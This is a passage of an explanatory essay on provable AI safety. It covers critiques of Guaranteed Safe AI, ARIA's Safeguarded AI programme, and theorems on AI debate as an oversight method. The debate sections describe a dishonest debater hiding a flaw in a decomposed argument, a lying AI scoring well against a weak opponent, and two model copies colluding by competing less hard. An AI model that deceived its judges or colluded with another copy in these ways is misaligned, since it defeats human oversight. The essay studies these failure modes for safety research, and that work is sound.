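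A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that it attacks the hardest version of the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check every order against a list of forbidden sequences. A proof that it never skips this check would only have to cover strings of letters, so it would not require simulating a body. The commenter is right that this is feasible, but the guarantee is weaker, because a newly designed virus that is not on the list would pass.

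Agustin Martinez Suñé replied that the approach doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, because the specification can contain probabilities. That corrects Dickson's description, but the probabilities still have to come from a world model. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, commented on Dickson's essay that he agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions, partly because he expects AI to become far better at mathematics. That should make proofs easier to find, but it will not supply the measurements that several of Dickson's examples depend on and that nobody has made.

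Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the general worry. They argue that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. This seems right, and a proof that lists its assumptions is easier to criticise than a good test score. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous plan can succeed with knowledge of a single weakness, while a guarantee of safety has to account for all of them.

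Human minds are the hardest thing to model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the paper's authors, describes the approach as suited to AIs that may be too good at exploiting human psychology for people to deal with directly. A commenter on the post asked how anyone would build a cautious model of human psychology. The method used for the warehouse does not work here, because the verifier could never approve a message if the model let people do anything at all after reading it. Someone would have to justify any limit the model placed on what people might do.

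Another comment in the discussion called it "risible" to think that useful cautious models are feasible. It added that monitoring the system while it runs would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second criticism is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and monitoring can reveal when it isn't accurate.

### Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original thesis, from early 2024, was that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that demonstrating this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

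The programme has since changed course twice. It had set aside £18 million for a team to train specialised AI to use its tools, but ARIA cancelled the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed and moved the money into developing the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

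The second change was to the programme's aim. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis from May 2026, Nora Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which she now directs, will instead use AI and formal verification to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, £22 million will go to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove properties of software and hardware in real use. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents, as well as code that runs on millions of Android devices.

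Ammann reports no working gatekeeper for a general-purpose AI. As evidence that verified software can resist attackers, she cites an earlier programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Attackers there failed to break verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system) on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Writing such proofs by hand becomes very expensive as systems grow, and the ARIA programme is betting that AI will reduce the cost.

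The first change of plan is modest evidence that the method does not depend on a particular AI. ARIA could drop its specialised models and let general-purpose ones use the tools, because the proof checker treats a proof the same way whatever produced it. The second change moved the work to a field where Dickson's objections are weakest, since a program is already a mathematical object. But how much help people get from AI still depends on the AI. Ammann lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, and whether alignment methods will still work after a paradigm change.

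### Debate as a proof

For many tasks, no one has a world model they trust, but people could judge the result given enough time. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for such cases. Two AIs defend opposite answers, and a human judge decides who won. Theorists study which questions the judge will get right if one debater argues honestly and well.

The judge in a debate may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a yes-or-no question that a circuit of s logic gates can answer. Alice, the first debater, writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts these values or names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of that gate, its claimed value and the values of its two inputs, which takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a circuit with about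 a billion gates, that is 33 bits. But the model assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies debaters with limited computing power. Suppose one AI has drafted a long legal contract and argues for it step by step, and the other points to a step it considers wrong. If people could check the whole argument given enough time, the judge needs to check only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. The honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation (polynomial in the length of the task) and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

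This assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider human judgements that are partly random. They define K so that changing the probability of each judgement by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. The judge then needs a number of human answers proportional to K². If every step is critical, K can be about as large as the number of steps, and a debate takes more human work than reading the whole argument. The constants are large too. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million human answers on the disputed step. A tighter analysis would presumably reduce this, but a "constant number" of answers can still be too large to be practical.

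The theorem makes no assumption about how the debaters are built. It does assume that they can predict human judgements accurately, and it does not cover judges who are consistently wrong.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Writing out every step takes a lot of work, so researchers would prefer debaters to break a claim into parts and examine only one of them. A dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows that one of the ranges contains a factor. But he cannot tell which without factoring the number, and if he has to challenge one range, he will probably choose one that has no factor.

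*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob only has to give each part a probability, in this case a 10% chance that the range contains the factor. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Since she can't find the factor either, she gains very little on average.

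The new rules make a correct argument harder for an honest Alice to defend, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every part of it. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each part by at most ε changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the argument that a majority do has ρ = 4. An argument that needs all of its q steps has ρ = q, which makes long mathematical proofs less stable. The paper suggests that debaters could hand those to a proof checker.

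The main theorem assumes that an honest Alice can find a stable argument and knows whether each part of it is true. She then earns a small positive payoff against any Bob. For any other strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with not much more computing power who keeps her average payoff roughly in proportion to how often she is right. The limit on Bob's computing power is modest only when arguments have few parts, because the bound on his size contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The first version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three other researchers, now co-authors, found and repaired the mistake.

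### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The theorem describes AI behaviour only at an equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use one in which Alice commits to the strategy that gives her the highest payoff once Bob has made his best reply. They prove that Alice then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly if two conditions hold. Both debaters must be within ε/ρ^(d+1) of their best payoffs, where d is the number of levels in the argument, and suitable arguments must be missing for no more than that same fraction of the questions.

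For ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers. This requires each debater to be within 0.0000024 of its best payoff, in a game where the last round alone can be worth up to 1. A suitable argument must also exist for all but about 2.4 questions in a million.

Training may never get that close. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him needs to know the true answers, and the paper states that nobody can run it. Training has to find him some other way, and ordinary gradient methods can fail even in very simple games. Suppose one player chooses x and wants the product xy to be large, while the other chooses y and wants it to be small. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both follow their gradients with a step size of 0.1, then after each step

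new x = x + 0.1y and new y = y − 0.1x,

and the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1%. The players spiral outwards, and the distance doubles about every 139 steps. Other update rules do converge in this game, but nobody has such a proof for large neural networks, which is one of the gaps that Resolution hopes to fill. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice, so that Alice always learns from a strong opponent.

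They also suggest using Alice's average payoff to judge whether training has worked. This is reliable only if Bob's strategy is close to the best reply to Alice's. Against a weak Bob, a lying Alice can also earn a high payoff, so the score would not reveal the lying. Two copies of one model might also compete less hard against each other if each treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

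The theorem's statement would be the same for recurrent networks or for programs that evolved by random variation. But whether its assumptions hold depends on the training method, the training questions and how well the debaters can learn. If any of these changed, developers would have to find out again how close training comes to the equilibrium. Even at the equilibrium, the result is an average over the training questions, so an AI that is wrong on 5% of them could be wrong on the most important ones.

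*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater, so a single AI has to convince the judge of the result of a computation that uses many human judgements. In general this is impossible, because if the result depends on every judgement, the judge has to check them all. But some results stay the same when a small share of the judgements change. Suppose the AI would have to misreport at least 10% of the judgements to support a false result, and must commit to its report before the judge chooses which judgements to check. Checking 44 at random would then expose a false result with about 99% probability, since 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.01. The actual protocols are more complicated, because later questions can depend on earlier answers.

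Some of these protocols hold against a cheating AI with unlimited computing power, and the others against one with a realistic amount. Neither kind requires the AI to have reached an equilibrium or to be honest. Chen and colleagues' guarantees therefore depend less on the training method than the debate theorems do, but they cover only human judgements with a special algebraic structure or computations that tolerate some errors.

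### The price of ignoring the AI's internals

Checking an AI's outputs does not depend on its architecture or require finding goals or beliefs inside it. But developers can rely on such a check only if they can define harm in terms of the world model. For a chatbot that gives advice, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification that seems easier, which is that the AI must never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying this requires a reliable way to extract the AI's beliefs, and such a method may have to be developed again for each architecture.

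Requiring proof of safety also makes a system less useful. A verifier that blocks everything is safe on any architecture but useless, and a real one will block many harmless actions because nobody can prove they are harmless. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but calls it uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. Developers could measure this loss as the share of safe and useful actions that fail the check. The share might be small for translating programs or driving carts, but for open-ended conversation it would, at present, be nearly all of them.
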